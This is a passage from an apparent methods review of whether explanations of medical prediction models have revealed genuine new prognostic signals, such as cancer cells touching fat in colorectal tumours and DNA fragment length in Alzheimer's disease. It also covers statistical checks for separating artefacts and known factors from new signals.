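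Researchers could avoid most of that penalty by testing code 98 alone in another registry. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of how researchers handle such questions when combining trials, recommends stating the expected direction in the protocol. Here, researchers would predict, before seeing the data, that unexamined nodes raise the odds of death more in regional than in localized disease. Schandelmaier and colleagues note that attempts to replicate such findings in trials are extremely rare. A registry study would be far cheaper than a trial because the patients' records already exist.

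## Have explanations surfaced signals that were new and held up?

At least one explanation has led to a signal that looks new and has held up in other patients. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, examined a model that predicts survival from microscope images of bowel tumours. The model gave its highest risk scores to images of cancer cells close to fat. Pathologists did not routinely look for this pattern, but two later learned to score it, and patients with a lot of it died sooner. Two other studies, one of hospital records and one of DNA in the blood, produced candidate signals with weaker evidence.

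### Cancer cells next to fat

Wulczyn and colleagues developed their model on 3,652 patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer. They tested it on 1,239 other patients from the same period (1984 to 2007) and 738 later patients (2008 to 2013), all from the Medical University of Graz in Austria.

One neural network finds the tumour on each slide. A second uses small patches of the tumour region to give the patient a risk score. The second network learned only from the images and from how long patients lived before dying of the cancer, with no labels marking the features pathologists consider important.

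The risk score had a five-year AUC of 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the later one. Adding it to a model with nine known features, such as age, grade and spread to the nodes, raised the AUC by 0.055 and 0.038. The gain was larger in stage II alone (0.120 and 0.085), probably because the known features are less useful for predicting outcomes there. For example, spread to the nodes can't distinguish between stage II patients because none of them have it.

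The researchers first used regression to try to reproduce the scores from the known features. These features accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in scores between patients, so the scores reflected more than stage and grade. The other 82 percent could include new signals, but it could also include known factors that the researchers had no data on. They list several, including the number of lymph nodes examined and tumour budding (small groups of cancer cells breaking away from the tumour's edge).

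They then used a separate network, trained to judge how similar two images look, to sort the patches into 200 groups. For each patient, they measured how much of the tumour fell into each group and used these amounts to reproduce the risk scores. All 200 groups accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the risk scores in the first test set and 80 percent in the later one. Ten of the groups accounted for 57 and 61 percent. Three pathologists reviewed example images from each of these ten.

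Sorting the patches first gave the pathologists sets of similar images they could describe in words. SHAP or LIME could have highlighted the patches that raised a patient's score, but someone would still have had to work out what those patches had in common.

Wulczyn and colleagues called one group of patches the tumour-adipose feature because its images show small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells beside a substantial amount of fat. These patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. Patches in which the cancer had invaded lymph or blood vessels, an established sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03.

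Another of the ten groups consisted of out-of-focus images, mostly of low-grade tumour, and was associated with lower risk scores. The low-grade tumour may explain this, but blur comes from the scan, not the disease. The analysis that found the new candidate therefore also found a possible artefact, and people had to look at the images to tell the two apart.

The researchers also tested how well the amount of the tumour-adipose feature predicted survival by itself. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

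| Patients | AUC of the whole model | AUC of the tumour-adipose feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II, first test group | 0.680 | 0.645 (0.598–0.700) |
| Stage II, later group | 0.663 | 0.634 (0.570–0.697) |
| Stage III, first test group | 0.655 | 0.629 (0.593–0.680) |
| Stage III, later group | 0.655 | 0.682 (0.638–0.743) |
| Both stages, first test group | 0.698 | 0.661 (0.629–0.694) |
| Both stages, later group | 0.686 | 0.682 (0.641–0.734) |

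The feature predicted survival almost as well as the whole model. There is no sign that its performance depends on stage. It performed slightly better in stage II in the first group and in stage III in the later group, and the intervals for the two stages overlapped in both groups.

Cancer cells meet fat when a tumour has grown deep into the bowel wall, so the feature might only reflect depth, which doctors already record as the T category. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only T3 tumours, which have grown through the muscle of the wall but not beyond its outer surface, and the feature was still associated with survival. The T category therefore doesn't fully explain the association, but differences in depth within T3 could still contribute, because some T3 tumours have only just reached the fat and others extend well into it.

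Finally, five people sorted 200 patches into those with the feature and those without, to test whether humans could recognise it. The two pathologists were right 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the time, and the three others did about as well or better (90.0 to 95.5 percent).

### Scoring the feature in new patients

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether pathologists could judge the feature across a whole tumour, which is harder than recognising it in a small image. The study used slides from 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples of the feature, then examined all the tumour slides under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored the feature as absent, in one place, in several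 places or widespread.

The hazard ratios below compare each category with patients who had none of the feature, after adjustment for stage.

| Tumour-adipose feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
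| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Four years after follow-up began, 29 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature were alive (46 percent), compared with 135 of the other 195 (69 percent). These figures do not take stage into account.

The main analysis, specified in advance, combined the "several places" and "widespread" categories. Defined this way, the feature predicted death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.55, 95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). The result for death from the cancer was not statistically significant (1.86, 0.95 to 3.62), but only 36 patients had a recorded cancer death, so a real effect would be easy to miss.

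L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as quantity-dependent, but it looks more like a threshold because only the widespread category had a raised risk. The two middle categories are too small to settle this. A study in new patients could use "widespread" as its main definition from the start.

After adjustment for age, sex, grade, tumour type, vessel invasion and the tumour's location in the colon, the widespread feature still significantly predicted death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.79) and death from the cancer (hazard ratio 2.19), although the interval for the second only just excluded 1 (1.01 to 4.75). The analysis did not adjust for tumour budding, so it can't show whether the feature adds prognostic information beyond budding.

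In 90 percent of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread, giving a kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for vessel invasion on routinely stained slides, so pathologists already rely on at least one feature that they agree on less well.

The patients were independent of the original study, but the team was only partly independent. Ellery Wulczyn was a joint first author of both papers, and his employer, Google, partly funded the second.

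### The same pattern, found by eye

*The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* reports that pathologists in Germany described a closely related pattern, Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), in the same year as the Graz study. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one gland or five tumour cells at its advancing edge directly touch fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. The five-cell minimum distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding, which involves single cells and clusters of up to four.

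Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how far the two patterns overlap. They went through the images that Wulczyn and colleagues had published:

- Of 175 images with the tumour-adipose feature, 117 (67 percent) met the definition of SARIFA.
- All 25 of the most typical images of the feature met it.
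- None of the 125 images without the feature met it.

SARIFA is therefore roughly a stricter version of the tumour-adipose feature. Most mismatches were images in which other tissue separated the tumour cells from nearby fat, or only mucus touched the fat. In a few, inflammation or nerve cells looked like cancer.

Reitsam and colleagues then asked whether the broader feature matters without direct contact. In a public collection of American tumours, 138 were SARIFA-negative, and 45 of those had the tumour-adipose feature. Survival was not significantly shorter in these 45 patients than in the other 93. The researchers take this as a sign that direct contact drives the association. That would make the human definition better than the model's, because the model groups by visual similarity and so mixes contact with closeness. But 138 patients are too few to rule out a smaller effect of closeness,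 and overall survival tended to be shorter in patients with the feature (P = 0.22).

Most of the later evidence concerns SARIFA. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined results from eight patient groups in six studies. After adjustment for other factors, SARIFA-positive patients had a higher risk of dying from the cancer (hazard ratio 1.77, 95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01, in 5,932 patients) and from any cause (1.53, 1.39 to 1.68, in 4,545). If 80 percent of SARIFA-negative patients avoided dying of the cancer for five years, a hazard ratio of 1.77 would mean that about 67 percent of SARIFA-positive patients avoided it.

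SARIFA also seems to add prognostic information beyond tumour budding. In two Finnish patient groups, SARIFA still predicted cancer deaths when both were in the same model, while budding was no longer a significant predictor after full adjustment. However, all the studies were retrospective, and there were too few to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Two of the four researchers who pooled the studies also belong to the group that developed SARIFA.

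Between 0 and 6 percent of early (T1 and T2) tumours are SARIFA-positive, compared with about 29 percent of all colorectal cancers in these studies, because tumours mostly touch fat in the layer beneath the bowel's outer surface. One study found that SARIFA predicted worse outcomes in both T3 and T4 tumours. SARIFA's frequency therefore depends strongly on how far the tumour has grown, but there is little sign that its link with survival does. Someone reading a ranking of inputs by global importance could easily confuse the two, as they could for the rare tumour types.

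*SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, a review, stresses that no pathologist had defined the tumour-adipose feature in advance, so the explanation deserves credit for finding it. In parallel work on SARIFA, German pathologists showed that the pattern could also be found without a model. Their work makes an artefact much less likely, because a quirk of the Graz scanner or the network would not have led them to the same pattern.

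The cause of this feature is still uncertain. Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours that had it. Wulczyn and colleagues noted that the feature resembles an irregular, infiltrating tumour edge, which pathologists had described before. Part of the signal could therefore be a more precise version of a known feature.

### 350 markers in 38 cancers

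Keyl and colleagues used much broader data, from 15,726 patients with 38 types of cancer who had drug treatment at University Hospital Essen in Germany. They gave a neural network 350 markers from blood tests, scans, diagnoses, treatments and tumour genetics. Its concordance index for overall survival was 0.76. Among patients with a recorded stage, the index averaged 0.75 within individual cancers, compared with 0.56 for stage alone.

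They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score of each unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. In its basic form, the share that unit j receives is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here, a is a unit's activity, w is the weight of the connection between two units, and R_k is the score of unit k in the layer above. Suppose a unit with a score of 0.8 received contributions of 3 from a blood test and 1 from age. The blood test gets three quarters of the score (0.6) and age one quarter (0.2). Each input's attribution is the sum of the shares it receives through all the units. Keyl and colleagues used a slightly modified rule, and chose the method because it is fast and gives a result for every patient.

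The most important markers were:

- C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation
- free triiodothyronine (fT3), a thyroid hormone
- performance status, a score for how well the patient copes with daily life
- whether the cancer had spread to distant organs
- lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases

Keyl and colleagues say their fT3 finding agrees with earlier research, but suggest that fT3 may matter more than doctors recognise. That makes it a candidate signal, although fT3 often falls in people who are seriously ill for any reason, so it could be a general measure of how sick they are.

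The researchers' handling of missing values adds another complication. They replaced each incomplete marker x with two inputs, x and 1 − x, and set both to 0 if the marker wasn't measured. The two inputs add up to 1 for patients who had the test and 0 for those who didn't, so they also encode whether a patient was tested. A marker's attribution is the sum of the attributions for its two inputs. If fT3 was missing for some patients, as seems likely, its attribution could reflect both the hormone level and a doctor's decision to check it. Registry columns that mix node counts with code 98 have much the same problem.

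### Checking the attributions against Cox models

To test the method, Keyl and colleagues compared the attributions with hazard ratios from single-marker Cox models. The correlation was 0.85 across all the markers in the Essen data. The often-quoted correlation of 0.93 covers only the markers also available in a second dataset, which had 18 variables.

Both figures suggest that the attributions reflect real associations with survival. They also mean a series of simple Cox models would have found much the same associations. Because those models did not adjust for other markers, a confounded association could appear in both analyses and look like confirmation.

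The explanation was more informative about how markers combine. For each pair, Keyl and colleagues tested whether the link between one marker and its attribution was steeper when the other marker was in its highest tenth or its lowest tenth. They found significant differences for 1,373 of 8,294 pairs (16.6 percent), after correcting for the number of tests. For example, a high CRP raised the predicted risk more in patients with few platelets (cell fragments that help blood to clot) than in those with many. They say nobody had described this interaction before.

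These tests examined the network's attributions, not patients' survival. They show that CRP's contribution to the network's prediction depends on platelets, and with thousands of patients even a slight difference in attributions can be statistically significant. Showing that CRP's association with survival also depends on platelets would require an interaction test on patients' outcomes.

The researchers ran such tests for some pairs and looked for the same interactions in 3,288 American patients with advanced lung cancer. The attributions for single markers were similar in the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.90. For interactions, the correlation was 0.59 (P = 0.021), which implies that it was based on about 15 pairs. By the same reasoning, the comparisons with Cox models used about 5 pairs in the Essen data and 13 in the American data. The results were mostly in the same direction,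 which is encouraging, but nearly all of the 1,373 interactions remain untested in other patients.

### Rare diagnoses and a favourable heart failure

Pooling 38 cancers helped with rare diagnoses, since a condition that affects a handful of people with one cancer may affect hundreds overall. Keyl and colleagues included diagnoses found in at least 200 patients and averaged each diagnosis's signed attributions across the patients who had it. Pain and breathing problems raised the predicted risk most (0.064 each), followed by fluid in the abdomen (0.056).

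Heart failure, however, lowered the predicted risk, as did gastritis and duodenitis (inflammation of the stomach and upper bowel). Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may record gastritis or duodenitis mainly when a patient has no more urgent problem. This is less convincing for heart failure, which is life-threatening. Selection is another possible explanation, as it was for asthma and pneumonia. Everyone in the study had drug treatment for cancer, and doctors may offer it to people with heart failure only if they are otherwise fairly well. The model may also have captured the harm from heart failure through other inputs, such as performance status.

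Doctors would question a finding that heart failure indicates a better prognosis, but an equally misleading attribution for an unfamiliar blood test would be much harder to notice, and a reader might mistake it for a discovery.

Some of the associations that Keyl and colleagues call previously unexplored are at particular risk of this. They include the importance of a liver enzyme in urethral cancer and of muscle volume in vulvar cancer. The comparison included any cancer in which at least 20 patients had the marker measured, and rankings based on so few people can change a lot by chance.

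The interpretation also changed between versions of the paper. In an early version, Keyl and colleagues wrote that blood clotting time and oxygen levels mattered most for patients who survived a long time. In the published version, they wrote that these factors mattered most for patients who died soon. The later statement is presumably a correction, and organ failure would explain it well, but most readers would have found the earlier one plausible too.

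### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The third case is about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease rather than cancer prognosis, but it shows how researchers can test an explanation directly. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by the company Prima Mente, to find out how it detects Alzheimer's from a blood sample.

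Blood contains short pieces of DNA released by dying cells. The model Pleiades represents their sequence and their methylation, chemical tags that help control genes. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades with samples from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier's predictions to depend mainly on methylation.

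Goodfire first found that the model's internal representations gave the classifier information about both methylation and fragment length. It then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks those representations into simpler components, and measured how much each component affected the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

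Goodfire then set the large model aside and calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genome regions, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. It resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 inputs selected in at least 90 of the samples. It then built a logistic regression from those 11 inputs and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Inputs to the simple classifier | AUC in 25 people | 95 percent confidence interval |
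|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Of the three, fragment length did best by itself, but its interval runs from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. The gain from adding the other two, from an AUC of 0.78 to 0.84, is even less certain. If about half of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by about 0.08, which is more than that gain.

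Goodfire warns that fragment length might predict Alzheimer's because it reflects the disease or because it correlates with a confounder. For example, white blood cells can break down while a sample waits in the laboratory, releasing long pieces of DNA. If staff handled samples from patients and healthy people differently, fragment length could distinguish the two groups even if it had nothing to do with the disease. Goodfire tried to reduce this problem by ranking the regions within each person, which removes a shift that affects all regions equally but not one that affects some more than others.

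The classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire sees this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the result would also be expected if the classifier relied on a quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected, although its partial success in the separate group of 25 is evidence against that. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way.

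### What the stronger cases have in common

The table compares the three leading candidates with code 98.

| Candidate | What the model received | Test outside the model | Evidence that it adds to known factors | Independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells next to fat | Microscope images | Pathologists scored it by eye | Hazard ratios adjusted for stage, grade and other factors | 258 patients, plus eight groups for the related SARIFA |
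| CRP with platelets | 350 clinical markers | Cox models for a small number of marker pairs | None for this pair specifically | About 15 interactions in 3,288 patients |
| DNA fragment length | DNA sequence and methylation | Logistic regression on fragment length alone | A higher AUC when combined with methylation, but very uncertain | 25 people |
| Code 98 | 18 registry variables | None | None | None |

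The two surprising candidates, cells next to fat and fragment length, both came from models given raw or nearly raw data. An image contains patterns that nobody has named, and an explanation can point to one. If a model is given a list of clinical markers, an explanation can only point to markers on that list, so any discovery has to be an effect of unexpected size or direction, or an unexpected combination of markers. Poorhasani and Iancu's models had just 18 preselected inputs, which left even less to find. But raw data also contain more irrelevant patterns, such as image blur and differences in how laboratories handle blood.

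In both cases, researchers also turned the explanation into something they could measure without the original model. Once pathologists had scored the tumour-adipose feature on glass slides, its link with survival no longer depended on the network. For code 98, the equivalent would be the yes-or-no input for whether nodes were examined.

None of the three studies used SHAP or LIME. Wulczyn and colleagues looked for recognisable patterns that could reproduce the model's scores, rather than dividing individual predictions among inputs in the usual way. Their success is therefore stronger evidence that people can learn from a model than that SHAP charts can reveal new signals.

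We cannot tell from these cases how often a candidate signal turns out to be real. Wulczyn and colleagues' method produced 200 groups of images, and the later studies followed up one. Keyl and colleagues found 1,373 interactions and could compare about 15 with outside data. Explanation methods produce candidates far faster than researchers test them, and candidates that fail are less likely to be published.

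## How can a known factor, an artefact and a new signal be told apart?

Testing a candidate signal takes far longer than producing one, so it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. Reading a coding manual takes minutes and a literature search takes hours, while collecting data on new patients can take years.

| Step | Result that settles the matter | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode the variable and check its raw values | The pattern vanishes once the analyst separates codes from real values | Artefact |
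| 2. Search the clinical literature for the factor under its plain name | Earlier studies found the same association | Known factor |
| 3. Change the model, the explanation method and the sample | The pattern appears in only one version, or just as strongly in data with nothing to find | Artefact or chance |
| 4. Add the factor to a simple model of known factors | Predictions do not improve | Known factor in another form, or nothing |
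| 5. Repeat the test in independent data | The improvement holds | New signal |
| 6. Choose a follow-up study | The study shows why the association exists | Confirms or overturns the class |

A finding that remains unresolved after the first four steps is still a candidate new signal. A known factor can also proceed to the later steps if the claim about it is new, for example that it matters at only one stage. Those steps then test that narrower claim.

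### What the column contains and when someone recorded it

A list of the most common values in Poorhasani and Iancu's positive-nodes column would probably have shown a spike at 98. Another quick check is to count the patients with more positive nodes than examined nodes, which should be zero. Poorhasani and Iancu also list marital status as an ordinal input, although categories such as "widowed" and "divorced" have no natural order.

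Timing can create an artefact even if every code is correct. Suppose 1,000 patients are due to have a useless operation three months after diagnosis. If 100 die before the operation and 450 of the other 900 live for five years, five-year survival is 50 percent with surgery and zero without it. A model would learn that surgery predicts survival, and SHAP values would correctly show that the model relies on it. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, because patients who had the operation could not have died before it.

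Node counts have the same weakness, since they usually come from an operation. Users of *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging the quality of prediction models (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), check whether each input would be available when doctors intend to use the model. The number of examined nodes would not be available for a forecast made at diagnosis.

The literature search should use the name of the disease or event rather than its registry code, since few clinical papers mention the codes. A search for "hepatoblastoma survival" will find much more than one for "histology 8970". For code 98, useful terms include "no lymph nodes examined" and NX, the staging label for nodes that nobody could assess.

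Even if the search finds nothing, the claim needs careful wording. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder disease, discusses a SHAP analysis in which low potassium or sodium was an important predictor. Low levels were present in 87.7 percent of patients with the disease and 48.1 percent of those without it. The review recommends calling this a model-associated predictor, not a risk factor that AI discovered. Severe illness, treatment, local testing habits or the timing of the blood test could each explain the association.

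### Looking for signals where there are none

Retraining on resampled patients and comparing several types of model will expose many unstable findings. Reporting the uncertainty takes little extra work. For example, *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* reports resampling-based 95 percent confidence intervals for SHAP importance.

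A negative control runs the analysis on data that should contain no signal. In one version, researchers randomly reassign the survival labels among patients with the same cancer and stage, then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of model settings. The AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher over many shuffles, information about the test patients is probably leaking into training.

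Repeated shuffles also show how important an input can look by chance. If b of B shuffled datasets give an input at least as much importance as the real data do, the P value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). An input with more importance in the real data than in any of 199 shuffled datasets has a P value of 0.005.

Shuffling the outcomes can expose chance findings but not artefacts in the data. Code 98 would lose its link with survival after shuffling, whether that link came from frailty, stage migration or the tumour itself.

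A second kind of negative control adds decoy inputs that cannot carry a signal. A decoy should resemble the real input, so for a rare tumour type it should mark the same number of patients at random. In the distant liver group, about 55 of 2,389 patients (2.3 percent) survived. A decoy that marks 24 of them has about a one in ten chance of including at least two survivors, which is a survival rate of 8 percent or more. About four in 40 decoys would look this good, so a real subtype has to do better to be interesting.

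Researchers can also test the signal on an outcome it should not predict, as Goodfire did with its Alzheimer's classifier and Parkinson's disease. For code 98, a suitable outcome is death from heart disease. A strong association would suggest that the code identifies frail patients.

### Adding the factor to a simple model

The most direct test of added value compares two nested models, one with only the known factors and one with the known factors plus the candidate. Both models should allow the known factors to have nonlinear effects. If they fit a straight line to age when risk actually rises faster in the very old, any input that is common in very old patients will seem to improve prediction.

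The log-likelihood measures how well each model fits. It adds up, over all patients, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the improvement:

$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

If the candidate adds nothing, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added term. With one added term, it exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

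Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients survive, including 80 of the 200 with unexamined nodes and 420 of the other 800. For simplicity, suppose also that the known factors predict a 50 percent chance of survival for everyone. The log-likelihood is then 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693.1. Adding whether nodes were examined changes the predictions to 40 percent for patients with unexamined nodes and 52.5 percent for the others, and raises the log-likelihood to −688.1. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 10.1, which gives a P value of about 0.0015.

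Strong evidence that a factor adds something doesn't mean that it adds much. In this example, the AUC rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. In a group as large as Poorhasani and Iancu's 18,884 regional colorectal patients, if a fifth had unexamined nodes, a survival gap of 2 percentage points between them and the rest would be statistically significant but would raise the AUC by less than 0.01.

The chi-squared rule works for standard models such as logistic and Cox regression, but not for comparing two CatBoost models. The one with the extra column can fit the training data better just because it has another column to split on. Researchers should instead compare the two models' log-likelihoods in patients not used to train either model.

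The AUC measures discrimination, so it also needs to be read alongside calibration. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, define calibration as the agreement between a model's estimates and the observed outcomes. In the example, the smaller model predicted 50 percent survival for patients with unexamined nodes, but only 40 percent survived. If it had predicted 40 percent, the known factors would have accounted for these patients' poor outlook.

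Poorhasani and Iancu report no calibration results, and their models would need recalibrating before anyone could run this check. They tried giving one outcome three or five times the weight of the other during training. A weight of five on survivors multiplies the predicted odds of survival by about five, so a patient with a 7.5 percent chance of survival would be given about 29 percent. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) warns about this effect and asks researchers to describe how they corrected for it. The shift in log-odds is roughly the same for every patient, so it doesn't necessarily change a SHAP ranking.

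Wulczyn and colleagues tested their image model's risk score by adding it to Cox models with nine known features. In stage III patients, the score had nearly the same adjusted hazard ratio in both test groups (1.42 and 1.39), but it raised the AUC by 0.065 in the first group and only 0.022 in the later one. The hazard ratios alone would have made the score look equally useful in both.

### Shuffling only what the other inputs cannot predict

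Researchers may also want to know whether an input gives a complex model information that the other inputs don't. Ordinary permutation importance is unreliable for this because shuffling a column breaks its links with every other column. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, prove for linear models that a useless input can keep a non-zero importance if it is correlated with useful ones. Testing on more patients does not fix this if the training data stay the same.

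Conditional permutation importance shuffles only the part of an input that the others can't predict:

1. Train a second model to predict the input from all the others. For tumour size, it might predict 40 mm for a patient whose tumour measures 46 mm, which leaves a residual of +6.
2. Shuffle the residuals among patients. If this patient receives a residual of −10, the new tumour size is 30 mm.
3. Run the original model on the altered data and measure how much worse its predictions become.
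4. Repeat the shuffle many times and average the results.

In symbols, the importance of input j is

$$\hat m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(\tilde x_i^{(j)})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

L is the prediction error, f is the model, and x̃ is the patient's data with input j replaced by its altered version. Dividing the average by its standard deviation gives a z score and a P value. Residuals make little sense for a yes-or-no input, such as whether anyone examined the nodes. As an alternative, Chamma and colleagues draw the new value from patients whom a random forest places in the same group based on their other inputs.

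In simulated data, only five of 100 inputs affected the outcome. As the correlations between inputs rose to 0.8, ordinary permutation produced too many false positives, while conditional permutation kept the false-positive rate at the intended 5 percent. Both versions ranked the inputs about equally well, so the conditional version's advantage is in deciding which inputs to accept as important. In data from 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers, ordinary permutation flagged 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age, and the conditional version rejected 16 of them.

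If two inputs are almost identical, conditional permutation gives both an importance of zero, because each can be predicted from the other. The two node columns would have this problem, so analysts should combine them before measuring importance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as dropping the input and retraining the model, so retraining would not solve the problem.

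Knockoffs are more elaborate decoys. The standard reference is a 2018 paper by Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv, cited in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024). Each input gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs contain. The model trains on the originals and copies together, and W is the importance of each original minus that of its copy. For a useless input, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.

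Large negative values therefore show roughly how many of the large positive ones are false. Researchers select every input with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where q is the share of false discoveries they will accept on average. If 20 inputs beat their copies by at least t and one copy beats its original by as much, the estimate is 2/20, or 10 percent.

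With q at 10 percent, the rule can't select fewer than ten inputs, because even with no negative values the fraction is 1 divided by the number selected. Knockoffs are therefore a poor choice for finding one or two signals among 18 registry variables. They suit problems like Goodfire's, which has 2,478 candidate measures of DNA fragment length. Chamma and colleagues warn that even slightly inaccurate copies can cause large errors. In their comparison, a knockoff method controlled false positives well but missed many real signals.

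### How much new data a replication needs

Before looking at the new data, researchers should fix the definition of the factor, any cutoffs and the expected direction of the effect. They should also check that the new data don't include patients from the original analysis. SEER and the National Cancer Database, a registry of cases from American hospitals, have many patients in common, so a result from one cannot independently confirm a result from the other unless researchers remove the overlap. Data from a country with different coding rules would be an even better test of code 98, because a coding artefact would be less likely to reappear.

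A replication also needs enough deaths to detect the effect. For a yes-or-no factor that a share p of patients have, an 80 percent chance of detecting a given hazard ratio (HR) at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about this many deaths:

$$D = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{p(1-p)(\ln \text{HR})^2}$$

SARIFA, a pattern in which cancer cells touch fat, occurs in about 29 percent of colorectal cancers and has a pooled hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer. A study needs about 117 cancer deaths to detect an effect of that size. The first study in which pathologists scored the related tumour-adipose feature had only 36 cancer deaths. Rarer features need larger studies, and detecting a tumour type that doubled the death rate but occurred in 1 percent of patients would take about 1,650 deaths.

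### Matching the follow-up to the signal

The most useful follow-up for code 98 is a chart review, in which clinicians read patients' medical records to find out why nobody examined their nodes. The reviewers should not know who survived, since they might otherwise look harder for signs of frailty in patients who died. Reviewing 200 records would give a reasonable estimate. If 60 percent of the patients had no operation, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 67 percent. Public SEER files don't contain medical records, so researchers would need a hospital or registry to take part.

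For a rare subtype, pathologists should re-examine the stored tissue, again without knowing the outcomes, because even a small error rate matters. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 patients have the subtype and registrars wrongly assign its code to 1 percent of the others. The code would then cover about 40 patients, and half of them would have a different tumour. If true survival were 57 percent with the subtype and 5 percent without it, survival among patients with the code would be about 31 percent.

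Researchers need to test DNA fragment length in a laboratory experiment as well as in a larger group of patients. They could split each blood sample in two and process one half immediately and the other a day later. If the delay changed fragment lengths by as much as they differ between patients and healthy people, sample handling could explain the signal.

A signal needs a trial when it would change treatment. The tumour-adipose feature could eventually need one, because doctors struggle to identify the few stage II patients who would benefit from chemotherapy after surgery. In Wulczyn and colleagues' first test group, 73 percent of stage II patients with high risk scores survived their cancer for at least five years, compared with 89 percent of those with low scores. If chemotherapy prevented a fifth of the cancer deaths in each group, it would help about 5 in 100 high-risk patients and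 2 in 100 low-risk ones. But a high risk of death doesn't show that chemotherapy works in those patients, and only a trial that randomly assigned them to have it or not would show that reliably.

### Why registries cannot settle treatment questions

Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, examined whether registry data could serve as a cheaper substitute for such a trial, using 141 randomized trials cited in American treatment guidelines. For each trial, they selected patients in the National Cancer Database who matched its entry criteria and treatments as closely as possible, then compared survival between the treatments.

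| Registry analysis | Hazard ratio within the trial's 95% confidence interval | Same conclusion on statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 56% | 41% |
| Adjusted for patient and tumour characteristics | 70% | 46% |
| Weighted to make the treatment groups similar | 64% | 45% |

Adjustment helped, but the correlation between the adjusted registry results and the trial results was only 0.26. The adjusted analyses found a significant difference between treatments 88 times, but the corresponding trial had found one in the same direction in only 30 of those cases (34 percent).

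Part of this disagreement comes from sample size. The median registry analysis had 6,543 patients and the median trial had 396, so registry analyses could detect small, real differences that a trial would miss. Comparing hazard ratios avoids that problem but is a lenient test of agreement, because small trials have wide confidence intervals. Even so, 30 percent of the adjusted registry hazard ratios fell outside the trials' intervals.

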